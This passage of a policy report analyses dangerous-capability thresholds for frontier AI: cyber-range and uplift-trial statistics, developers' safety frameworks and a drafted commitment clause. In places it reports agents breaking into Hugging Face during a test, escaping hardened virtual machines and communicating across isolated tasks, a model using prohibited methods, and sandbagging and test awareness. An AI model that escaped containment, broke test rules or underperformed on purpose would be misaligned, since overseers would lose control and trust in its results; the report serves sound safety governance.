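The jump from 3 to 6 is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because two equally good versions of Mythos Preview would still show a gap at least that wide about 37 percent of the time. The results on a second range are stronger evidence. The first version could not finish "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

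Both ranges are easier than most real targets because they have no active defenders and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. Such ranges suit a rule-out well, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is no threat to a defended one. A rule-in requires active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses AI agents with access to the network's monitoring systems as defenders.

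Later in 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far in the 32-step test as Claude Opus 4.5 had, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Anyone can download the weights of both models. Across its cyber tests, AISI estimated that such models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

Results for stronger closed models come from different tests, so they can't go in the same table. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra completed multi-stage attack scenarios 59 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks against real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Anthropic reported in a later system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 equalled or beat Mythos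 5 across the company's internal cyber tests.

### Tools and computation

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the model's ability. Computation, measured in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), matters most on long tasks. Performance on AISI's range rose by up to 59 percent when models got 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, and it showed no sign of levelling off. A result of 0 of 10 therefore applies only to the token budget tested, and the same model might finish with a larger one.

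AISI uses a much tighter limit of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare models over several years. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. The resulting scores are adequate for tracking a trend, but not for concluding that a model is below the threshold.

The tools a model is given can matter just as much. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours. With the standard software around it, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold at best, but with an experimental set-up it achieved 427-fold. A tester using only the standard software would have wrongly concluded that the model could not reach 300-fold.

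To counter weak elicitation, Anthropic tests versions of its models without safety training, so that refusals do not lower the score. It also gives them specialised tools, rewrites its prompts after studying failures and reports the highest score from any version. For cyber tasks, a tester should also run the model at several budgets and publish a curve of score against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the tester has not found the model's limit.

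A budget should also reflect what an attacker would spend. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker whose model succeeded once in twenty runs would pay about $1,700 in computation for each network taken over. That is very little compared with a ransom from a large company, so attackers could afford far more than 100 million tokens.

### How many trials

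Anterola and colleagues set the threshold at the first complete intrusion and require the rate of full completions to be "distinguishable from zero". They test this with the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for finding the range of true success rates that fit a given number of successes. The model crosses the threshold when the lower end of the interval is above zero. They intend this requirement to keep a single lucky run from deciding the result.

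It doesn't do that. If a model has succeeded even once, its true success rate can't be zero, so the lower end of the interval is always above zero. With one success in n trials, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is

> 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

which comes to 0.25 percent for ten trials and 0.025 percent for a hundred. Both are positive, so the rule amounts to "at least one success". If that one success came from a flaw in the simulation or a mistake in the grading, the interval offers no protection.

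Under this rule, the verdict also depends on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold in ten trials and a 63 percent chance in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues propose that testers fix the number in advance so they can't keep adding trials until they get the result they want. But a developer that chose the number itself would have a reason to choose a small one.

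The opposite mistake is to read too much into failures. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row. Ten straight failures are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26 percent. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6, with 0 of 10, as having a success rate below 5 percent. They do the same for Opus 4.5, though in AISI's April results only five of its fifteen runs went up to 100 million tokens, and five failures are compatible with a rate as high as 45 percent. The true rates may well have been under 5 percent, given that Opus 4.5 typically got only a third of the way, but zero completions in so few runs can't establish that.

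To rule out a 5 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs to see the model fail 59 times in a row. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 5.1 percent chance of failing 58 straight attempts (0.95^58) and a 4.8 percent chance of failing 59 (0.95^59), so 59 is the smallest number that brings the chance below 5 percent.

### A decision rule for the running example

The illustrative line set the threshold at one successful takeover in twenty attempts. Requiring 59 failures out of 59 would enforce it, but would also rule out many models well below it. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a success. More trials allow a fairer rule, because the tester can tolerate a few successes. The table shows how often a model would pass as below the threshold.

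| True success rate | No successes in 10 trials | No successes in 59 trials | At most 4 successes in 181 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 55% | 96% |
| 3% | 74% | 17% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The 181-trial version is as strict as the 59-trial version with a model right at the threshold, and it clears nearly all models at 1 percent. A better rule for the example, which is still an illustration that nobody has adopted, might read:

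The developer runs the model 181 times, without refusals and with 100 million tokens per run, on simulated company networks chosen by an outside tester. If the model takes over the network without human help in four runs or fewer, it is below the threshold, and if it does so in five or more, the safeguards apply.

Fifteen or more successes would show, again with 95 percent confidence, that the model's rate is above 5 percent. A result of 5 to 14 is inconclusive, and the rule treats the model as over the threshold. Developers may object that a model with a rate of 3 percent would, about 63 percent of the time, get safeguards it does not strictly need. That seems acceptable, since a developer that thinks the result is unfair can run more trials, provided it fixes the larger number of trials and the new cut-off beforehand.

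At $85 a run, 181 runs cost about $15,400. Building the networks would cost much more, and the tester needs several, because 181 runs on one network mostly show how the model does on that network. Someone also has to read the logs of successful runs, because a takeover should not count if the model broke the rules or exploited a bug in the simulation. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 repeatedly used prohibited methods in two coding tasks.

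Testers also need to measure how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports cyber results as the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in 30 tries. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each try would have a 79 percent chance of solving a challenge at least once in 30 tries. This measure is a sensible way to look for the first signs of an ability, but it would be a mistake to compare its results with a 5 percent threshold for single attempts.

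An alert threshold can be much cruder, because it only triggers closer testing. One full completion, in any number of attempts, is a good reason to start the 181 runs, but it might come too late to leave time for preparing safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in February 2026, and Mythos Preview finished the range two months later. An alert at an average of 11 steps, which Opus 4.5 reached in November 2025, would have given five months' notice.

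How soon to retest depends on how fast models improve. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows about 2.4-fold in six months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded this trend. A fixed interval is not enough, because the second version of Mythos Preview finished a range that the first could not, with no new model release in between. In the running example, the developer could retest every three months and whenever it changes the model, gives it better tools or lets users use more computation on a task.

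### Uplift trials and their small samples

Developers can't stage a biological attack as a test, so they use a written task to measure how much a model helps people. In Anthropic's virology trial, experts with PhD-level training wrote step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the model. Graders scored the instructions and counted critical failures, up to a maximum of 18.

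This trial produced uplifts of 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, up from 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Both were just under the preset warning sign of 2. Experts using Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, which implies about 0.339 for the group without it. An average of 0.678, only 0.01 higher, would have reached the warning sign.

Trials of this size can't support such a fine distinction. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier trial, on planning how to acquire a weapon, had 8 to 10 people per group. If the virology trial had ten people per group and individual scores typically varied by 0.2 around the average, the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5's uplift would run from about 1.3 to 3.0. The later system card restates the score with Opus 4.5 as 0.61, which would lower the uplift to about 1.8 if the other group's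 score stayed the same.

The trials also differed in length, giving participants two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Anthropic rightly compares each model with a group that had the same amount of time, but extra days may help one group more than the other. To show a trend across models, the company would need to keep the conditions the same.

Anthropic had a second warning sign, an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8. With Opus 4.6, the company lowered the threshold to 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach, on the grounds that this better reflects the obstacles people face when they turn instructions into laboratory work. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both thresholds. The next model, Mythos Preview, would have triggered the original warning with its average of 4.3, as reported in *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card.

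Anthropic's reason for changing the mark is decent, because even one critical failure would probably ruin the attempt. From the start, it had also described the old mark as very conservative. Still, outsiders can't rely on a preset mark that changes as models get close to it. A developer with good reason to change a mark could report results against both the old and new marks for a few models.

A later trial used a different decision rule. Twenty molecular biologists designed new laboratory procedures, some with Claude's help. Anthropic decided beforehand to look for both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The assisted group scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was likely to succeed, so the company concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. The second condition is useful because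 an improvement from a very poor score to a poor one is not dangerous, even if the score doubles. With so few participants, though, a model that enabled one person in twenty to succeed could easily have produced no successes in the trial.

### The threshold exceedance framework

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) is the most thorough attempt to standardise such trials. It sets out criteria for who may take part, which parts of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack the plans must cover, and how large an effect has to be. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, then applied these criteria to an unreleased model. The 527 participants had little technical training, and each wrote a plan for one kind of attack.

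The design has three groups. The first planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The second planned without the model and then stopped. The third had the model from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with the unaided plans from the other two groups shows how much the model helps people who start without a plan. Comparing the first group's two versions shows how much the model improves an existing plan. The 67 expert graders did not know which plans had involved the model, and each plan's score was based on four to six ratings.

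The model counted as giving material uplift only if at least one measure of plan quality met two conditions in both comparisons. The improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level after correcting for the number of measures. It also had to be at least 10 percent of the measure's range, so that a real but tiny effect would not count.

Only the radiological plans met these conditions. Two further criteria did little to distinguish the fields, because the model exceeded both in every field. Experts rated its instruction as expert-level in 19 percent of biological cases and 69 percent of chemical ones, against a threshold of 10 percent. The developers then trained the model to address the radiological problem and updated their content filter. When retested, the model fell below the thresholds.

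With roughly 35 to 49 people per group in each field, this trial is far more informative than Anthropic's. But under its decision rule, a model could help beginners a great deal and still pass because it did little for people who already had a plan. Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one field the two effects were significant in opposite directions. A large effect in either comparison should be enough to cross a safety threshold.

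The framework also treats the lack of a significant effect as a pass, which repeats the problem of the ten straight failures. An earlier RAND Corporation trial found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with and without a language model, but with only 15 teams, it could not rule out a sizeable effect. Properly ruling one out would require the whole confidence interval for the improvement to lie below 10 percent of the range.

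Developers also differ widely in how large an effect they require. In Anthropic's virology trial, Opus 4.5 raised the average score by about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was just short of doubling the score, but more than three times the minimum improvement that Gupta and colleagues require. The participants and tasks were different, so the Amazon rule can't be applied directly to Anthropic's trial. But a regulator that specified only "a significant uplift" would leave the company to set the threshold.

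### Saturated tests

Rule-out tests quickly stop being useful. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks on every attempt, even with the tight limit on tokens. By February 2026, Anthropic's automated biology tests no longer helped it rule out the higher of its two thresholds, and most of its tests of AI research ability had also stopped being useful.

For AI research, Anthropic fell back on surveying 16 staff about whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could do so already. The company then followed up with these last five, reported that they had either meant something else or become more pessimistic, and counted the result as 0 of 16. But it had followed up only on answers that pointed toward the threshold, and the other eleven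 might have changed their minds too. A survey like this needs a cut-off set in advance and the same follow-up for every respondent.

A perfect score may also mean that the model saw the answers in training. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39 percent on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the drop may come from harder tasks, but the original score was of no use for setting a threshold.

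The remedy is to have the next test, built from recent or unpublished tasks, ready before the current one saturates. AISI is building new ranges and adding active defences to them. When a rule-out test stops working, the developer should treat the ability as present until a better test is ready. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, several weeks before it reached a firm conclusion.

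### Models that suspect a test

The statistics above all assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognised a test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, could fail 181 times in a row even if it were able to do the task. The risk arises when the model has some reason to score low, for instance because a high score would lead to restrictions. Recognition alone does not invalidate a test of ability, because a model that recognises a test may still do its best.

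Developers need to look beyond what a model writes to tell whether it suspects a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic therefore also looked for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity, then suppressed them to see what changed. Testers can use the same method when measuring a dangerous ability. If the score rises when the signs are suppressed, the original score was too low. If it stays the same, the case for ruling out the ability is stronger, although researchers can only suppress the signs they know how to find.

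More realistic tests would also give a model less reason to suspect it is being tested, but realism adds risk. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while taking a cyber test. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its own tests. Testers therefore have to make a simulated network convincing while isolating it from real ones, and they should check that isolation before the first run.

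## Writing the commitment: trigger, response and conditions for resuming

A test result doesn't commit the developer to anything until someone has written down what the developer must do about it. In the running example, the test counts network takeovers in 181 runs. The developer still has to decide what a count of five would require it to do with a model that its own engineers may already use every day. It will decide more honestly before it knows the count.

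### What a complete commitment contains

A complete commitment has ten parts. Leaving any of them out gives the developer a way to cross the line without breaking its word.

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Staff use a dangerous model inside the company, and no promise applies |
| Trigger | Nobody can tell when the duty begins |
| Who makes the determination | Executives can treat the test result as advice |
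| Unclear evidence | An inconclusive test counts as a pass |
| Required safeguards | A token measure is enough |
| Deadline | The safeguards stay "in progress" while people use the model |
| What stops | The company delays the release but trains a stronger version |
| What allows resumption | Management ends the pause when it likes |
| Exceptions | The company invents them under pressure |
| How the text may change | The company moves the threshold after seeing the score |

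Coverage is often weakest for models that a company uses only internally. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers models it has released and, "in some cases", internal ones that might evade oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes further by requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) before any large-scale internal use of a model at the High cyber level. This rule does not cover small-scale use, even though a handful of engineers could still accidentally let such a model act on somebody else's network.

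Companies also differ on what they commit to halt. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine safety frameworks, but only six of those also had conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's, for example, covered only deployment. A company that halts only deployment still has the model on its servers, where thieves can steal it and the company's own agents can misuse it.

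METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, the template mentioned earlier, has usable wording for unclear evidence and deadlines. If the developer can't find reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a hazardous ability, it must act as though the model has it. A committee and an outside organisation decide together which abilities the evidence rules out. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development until it can. But the template's entry for cyberattacks requires only that the developer study whether the model could cause a catastrophe and, if so, "consider adopting requirements". METR wrote the template for companies behind the frontier and recommends more detail for leading companies.

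The rules for changing a policy tend to give outsiders little warning. Under METR's template, a committee approves changes at least two weeks before adoption, but the public learns of them only on adoption. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. A detailed changelog lets readers see what changed, but they can't object beforehand.

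### Three companies' wording on cyber capability

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds, as mentioned earlier, can give different verdicts on the same model. The table compares their wording with Anthropic's.

| Company and version | Cyber threshold | What an assessor has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | What the model can do |
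| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | What the model can do without a person guiding it |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm the model adds to a world without generative AI |
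| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None | Nothing |

OpenAI had announced a rewrite but was still applying version 2 when it placed Astra at the Critical level in September 2026. Anthropic named cyber operations in its 2025 policy but acknowledged that the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues compared the texts in July 2026 and found that version 3.0 of the policy had dropped the category without defining either the threshold or the safeguards. Version 3.4, which took effect that month, does not restore the category.

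Suppose a model can take over reasonably well-defended networks from start to finish, but only at companies that use one ageing logistics program, and a hundred companies still run it. This capability fits OpenAI's wording on automated operations. At $4 million per takeover, the figure used earlier for larger companies, breaking into all hundred would cause $400 million in damage. That is well short of a catastrophe, so Google DeepMind could reasonably conclude that the model did not meet its threshold.

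A model could also add severe expected harm without automating anything. For example, it might give a skilled team the one piece of expertise it lacks for sabotaging a power grid, while people carry out every step. OpenAI's High threshold might still apply, because it covers removing bottlenecks to cyber operations and includes automation only as an example, but an assessor would have to argue that it does.

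Anthropic's policy would not require safeguards for either model based on its cyber ability, and the same would be true of Astra if Anthropic had built it. Anthropic still tests for cyber capability, and it handles legal requirements such as California's in separate documents. The gap is therefore in the voluntary policy and doesn't mean the company ignores the risk.

OpenAI's wording is easier to apply because testers can observe whether a model completes an attack. DeepMind's is closer to what matters, which is harm, but the company has to estimate that harm, and the estimates for cybercrime rest largely on guesses. An advantage of DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, is that the company can't argue that its model adds nothing because a rival's model already does the same. OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no baseline, but its High threshold for biology compares the model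 with the tools available in 2021.

### The circular condition for resuming

Once a model reaches the Critical cyber level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". This condition is circular because the framework describes the Critical standard only as the one that safeguards must meet for development to resume. The entries for the High level refer to appendices that describe suitable controls, but the Critical entries refer to none. Read literally, the condition is even weaker, because OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards to end the halt. A general rule elsewhere in the framework does require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but outsiders cannot tell how much is sufficient.

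AI Lab Watch made a broader form of this complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version. It found the structure better than before, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't state a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI wrote the standard while applying it. On 7 August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described those controls, and some training of Astra was already running under them. The 1 September announcement confirming the Critical level included a section on the safeguards such models require. These documents answer part of the complaint, but because OpenAI wrote the standard after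 the trigger, it may have fitted the standard to what it could already do.

#### Publishing the criteria in advance

The August controls show that a developer can write criteria that people can check. One requires network isolation good enough that a single compromised service does not open a path to the internet. Another gives staff 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if the evidence is still unclear. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation used to run the monitored models. Teams have to plan for the extra computation, which is another reason to publish early.

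A list of controls can still fail to contain a strong model. In October 2026, OpenAI set its strongest models to attack its own training environment. According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic gives a related reason for no longer listing controls in advance, which it found "overly rigid" for models that do not exist yet.

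A developer can avoid both problems by publishing the result that the safeguards must achieve and leaving the choice of controls open. The running example already contains such a result. With 5,000 extra attempts a year and $4 million of damage per success, the added harm is

> $20 billion × success rate without safeguards × share of attempts the safeguards let through

and the limit was $1 billion. The two rates multiplied together therefore have to be 5 percent or less. If the model takes over the network in 60 percent of runs, the safeguards may let through at most one attempt in twelve. Testers can measure the product directly by repeating the intrusion test with the safeguards switched on, so the trigger and the condition for resuming use the same unit.

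For the test to work, the testers have to behave as criminals would. A run should include retries from new accounts, because a filter that blocks eleven attempts in twelve does little to stop someone who can keep trying.

#### A higher bar for resuming than for stopping

If the same score triggers the safeguards and releases the developer from them, the developer can keep making small changes and retesting until a model passes by chance. The earlier rule cleared a model with at most 4 takeovers in 181 runs. The table shows what happens over three tries under that rule and under a stricter one that allows at most one takeover.

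| True success rate | Clears "at most 4" in one try | In three tries | Clears "at most 1" in one try | In three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | over 99% | 46% | 84% |
| 3% | 37% | 74% | 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A system right at the 5 percent limit has a one in seven chance of passing under the ordinary rule within three tries. Under the stricter rule, its chance is about one in 340. The stricter rule also makes a system with a true rate of 1 percent more likely than not to fail its first attempt. That seems a fair burden to place on a developer that has already crossed the line, because it can improve the safeguards and try again, while the public can't undo a release.

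The higher bar sets only how strong the evidence must be, so it needs to be paired with a published criterion for what the evidence must be about.

#### RAND's security levels

The RAND Corporation's report *Securing AI Model Weights* already provides a public scale for security against theft of a model's weights. It defines each level by the attacker that the defences have to stop. METR summarises Security Level 3 as protecting against most malicious actors and insider threats, Level 4 against standard operations by leading cyber organisations, and Level 5 against their top-priority operations.

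The levels specify which attackers a company must stop rather than which protections it must use, so the company can change its methods and still keep the same promise. The scale also lets readers see when a company weakens its commitment. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, but it plans protections for itself that are at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard. Since May 2025, that standard has excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers it must protect against.

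But securing the weights is not enough, because it doesn't prevent a paying customer from persuading the model to carry out an attack, or the model from attacking an outside network while its weights remain secure on the company's servers.

#### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence and must argue for the conclusion. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to release in a particular setting. If staff use a model that can break into networks, the top claim might be that the model will not attack anyone outside the company. Narrower claims would support it: the model has no path to the internet, monitors detect attempts to find one, and staff respond before an attempt succeeds. Each would have test results attached, and a critic could challenge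 one claim without disputing the whole argument.

A case that a model is safe for 50 engineers to use in an isolated environment doesn't show that it's safe for a million customers, so the developer needs a new case at each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also divides safeguards by stage, with containment during research, monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse on release.

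In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do contain firm procedures, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, described for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn:

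- The documentation covers alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring.
- Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
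- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company immediately starts a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

The last rule is the most useful for resumption because permission to continue lasts only as long as the argument for it holds. Under the Preparedness Framework's wording, by contrast, a company would have no further condition to meet once it had specified its Critical safeguards. The dissenting report is also a good idea, since the people who write a safety case usually want the run to go ahead.

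Still, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a veto doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic has the same problem, since its recommendations now ask a developer for a "strong argument" instead of a list of controls. Anthropic acknowledges that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly and would prefer third parties to judge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation, which would let someone with less at stake decide. Whoever judges it, a safety case works best when it argues for a specific number, such as the 5 percent above, because without one a document can persuade readers mostly by its length and organisation.

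### What happens when a rival goes first

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards, or judge only the risk it adds, when rivals lack comparable safeguards. OpenAI introduced one in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, having previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* set conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and that its safeguards must stay "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

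Google DeepMind's wording is milder. The company warns that its framework will reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This describes the limits of acting alone, though a company could later cite it as a reason to do less.

Anthropic instead lists the situations in which it will hold itself to a stricter standard. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their efforts, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will make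 a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

Under these clauses, OpenAI needs evidence before it may relax, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay applies only when it has evidence. Companies rarely have clear evidence about their rivals' unreleased models, so Anthropic may continue in a doubtful case. In Anthropic's policy, a model is "highly capable" only if it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that was outstanding at hacking but had not crossed that threshold would trigger none of the promises to delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

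Anthropic requires extra approval if the risk from other companies' models plays a major role in its decision to go ahead. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the risk report, but in this case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it too. The report must also describe how rivals compare and what Anthropic has done to press for regulation. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

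The case for such clauses is that a company that stops alone may achieve nothing, because its customers could move to a developer with weaker safeguards and it could lose the money and models it needs for safety research. Anthropic replaced its earlier unconditional commitment for this reason. A conditional clause written in advance is also better than a promise that the company abandons as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

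The objection to these clauses is that every company can use the same excuse. Suppose three companies each offer a model that alone would let criminals do $12 billion of damage a year. If one company withdraws its model, the criminals switch to the other two, and the damage stays at $12 billion. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing, so none of the three clauses requires any company to stop. OpenAI's condition on overall risk doesn't prevent this, because the third release barely increases overall risk. Requiring stronger safeguards than the rival's helps more, but if the rival has none, almost any safeguard would meet the requirement.

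The two arguments are compatible, since one concerns what a single company can achieve and the other concerns what happens when every company reasons that way. A drafter can at least narrow the clause. It should count only models that people can already use, not those the company expects a rival to release, and it should require the rival's model to have crossed the same threshold on the same test. It should also expire, so that the company has to make the argument again.

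### The running example as a full clause

The following text is an illustration, and no company or government has adopted it. "Takeover" means that the model gains control of a simulated company network without human help.

> 1. This commitment covers every model the developer trains or runs, including models that only its staff or its own AI agents use.
> 2. The developer tests each model every three months, and whenever it changes the model, its tools or the computation that users can spend on a task. A model that averages fewer than 11 steps on a 32-step practice network passes. Any other model attempts 181 takeovers, without refusals and with 100 million tokens per run, on networks that an outside tester chooses. The model is over the threshold if five or more attempts succeed.
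> 3. The outside tester counts the takeovers. Within seven days, the safety committee of the developer's board publishes its decision. The committee may place a model over the threshold on other evidence, but may not clear a model with five or more takeovers.
> 4. The developer treats a model as over the threshold until it passes its first test, whenever a test is overdue, and whenever credible evidence suggests that the model deliberately underperformed.
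> 5. While a model is over the threshold, only vetted customers may use it. The developer monitors all use with tools, keeps internal use isolated from outside networks and protects the weights at RAND Security Level 3.
> 6. A new model needs these safeguards before anyone uses it outside testing. If a model already in use crosses the threshold, the developer ends public access within 72 hours and puts the other safeguards in place within 28 days.
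> 7. If the developer misses the 28-day deadline, it stops all use and training of that model, and of any model at least as capable, except for work on the safeguards.
> 8. Work that stopped under paragraph 7 may resume when an outside auditor confirms that the safeguards are in place. Public access may begin or resume when outside testers have spent 30 days looking for ways round the safeguards and then, using the best one they found, achieved at most one takeover in 181 runs. Either permission lapses if somebody finds a flaw that would have changed the result.
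> 9. If the public can already use a rival's model that has crossed the same threshold on the same test, the developer may widen access to its own for 90 days. The board and the outside tester must first agree, in published reasons, that doing so adds no significant harm. The developer may not relax the security of the weights.
> 10. The developer publishes any change to this text 30 days before it takes effect. A change that loosens the text does not apply to models already in training.

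The commitment covers internal models because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was involved. The 11-step screen limits the cost of testing, since a developer may have dozens of small models that could never complete the network test.

The board committee can make the outcome stricter than the count implies, but not more lenient. This removes the most tempting use of its discretion, but if a badly built network puts a harmless model over the threshold, the committee cannot correct the result. The developer can instead rerun the test on better networks. The text does not specify who pays the outside tester, which affects how independent the count is.

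Vetted access is the main safeguard because Anterola and colleagues estimate that it keeps the added harm from a very capable model to about $0.3 billion a year across all routes of attack. Their figures are guesses, and a regulator with better ones might require more. Security Level 3 suits this red line because the harm it addresses comes from ransomware gangs. A red line about power grids would need at least Level 4, since states would be among those likely to try to steal the model.

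The 28-day period is close to METR's four weeks, but it starts at the determination instead of at the start of testing. The exact figure of 72 hours is harder to justify. Switching the public back to an older model takes little time, but some customers will be using the new one to defend their own networks and will need a warning. Stopping work on equally capable models prevents the developer from continuing the same project under another name.

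The condition for public access uses the stricter rule from the table above and requires testers to use their best method in every run. Otherwise, 180 clumsy attempts could fail to reveal a technique that works every time, and criminals would share that technique within days. Criminals will have more than the testers' thirty days to search after release, so the permission lapses when somebody finds a new flaw.

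The exception for rivals makes the commitment less strict. It is there because a company under commercial pressure will probably look for a way out, and an exception that requires a joint decision, published reasons and an expiry date is easier to police than a rewritten policy. The exception does not solve the problem of the three companies, because each company's testers could honestly agree that one more model adds little.

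The rule on changes also has a drawback. If the test turns out to be badly designed, the developer must still use it for every model already in training. But without the rule, a company could loosen the threshold after seeing a model's score, and the other nine paragraphs would bind it only when it was willing to accept the result.

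## How developers adopted thresholds and later changed them

Companies rewrite these commitments often. Anthropic put nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force between September 2023 and July 2026, and made some of the biggest changes just as its models were nearing a threshold.

### Who drafts a threshold and who signs it off

A company's own specialists usually write the first draft of its thresholds. In the frameworks METR compared, Google DeepMind says it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. OpenAI's internal advisory group, which makes recommendations about individual models, also approves the threat models behind the thresholds.

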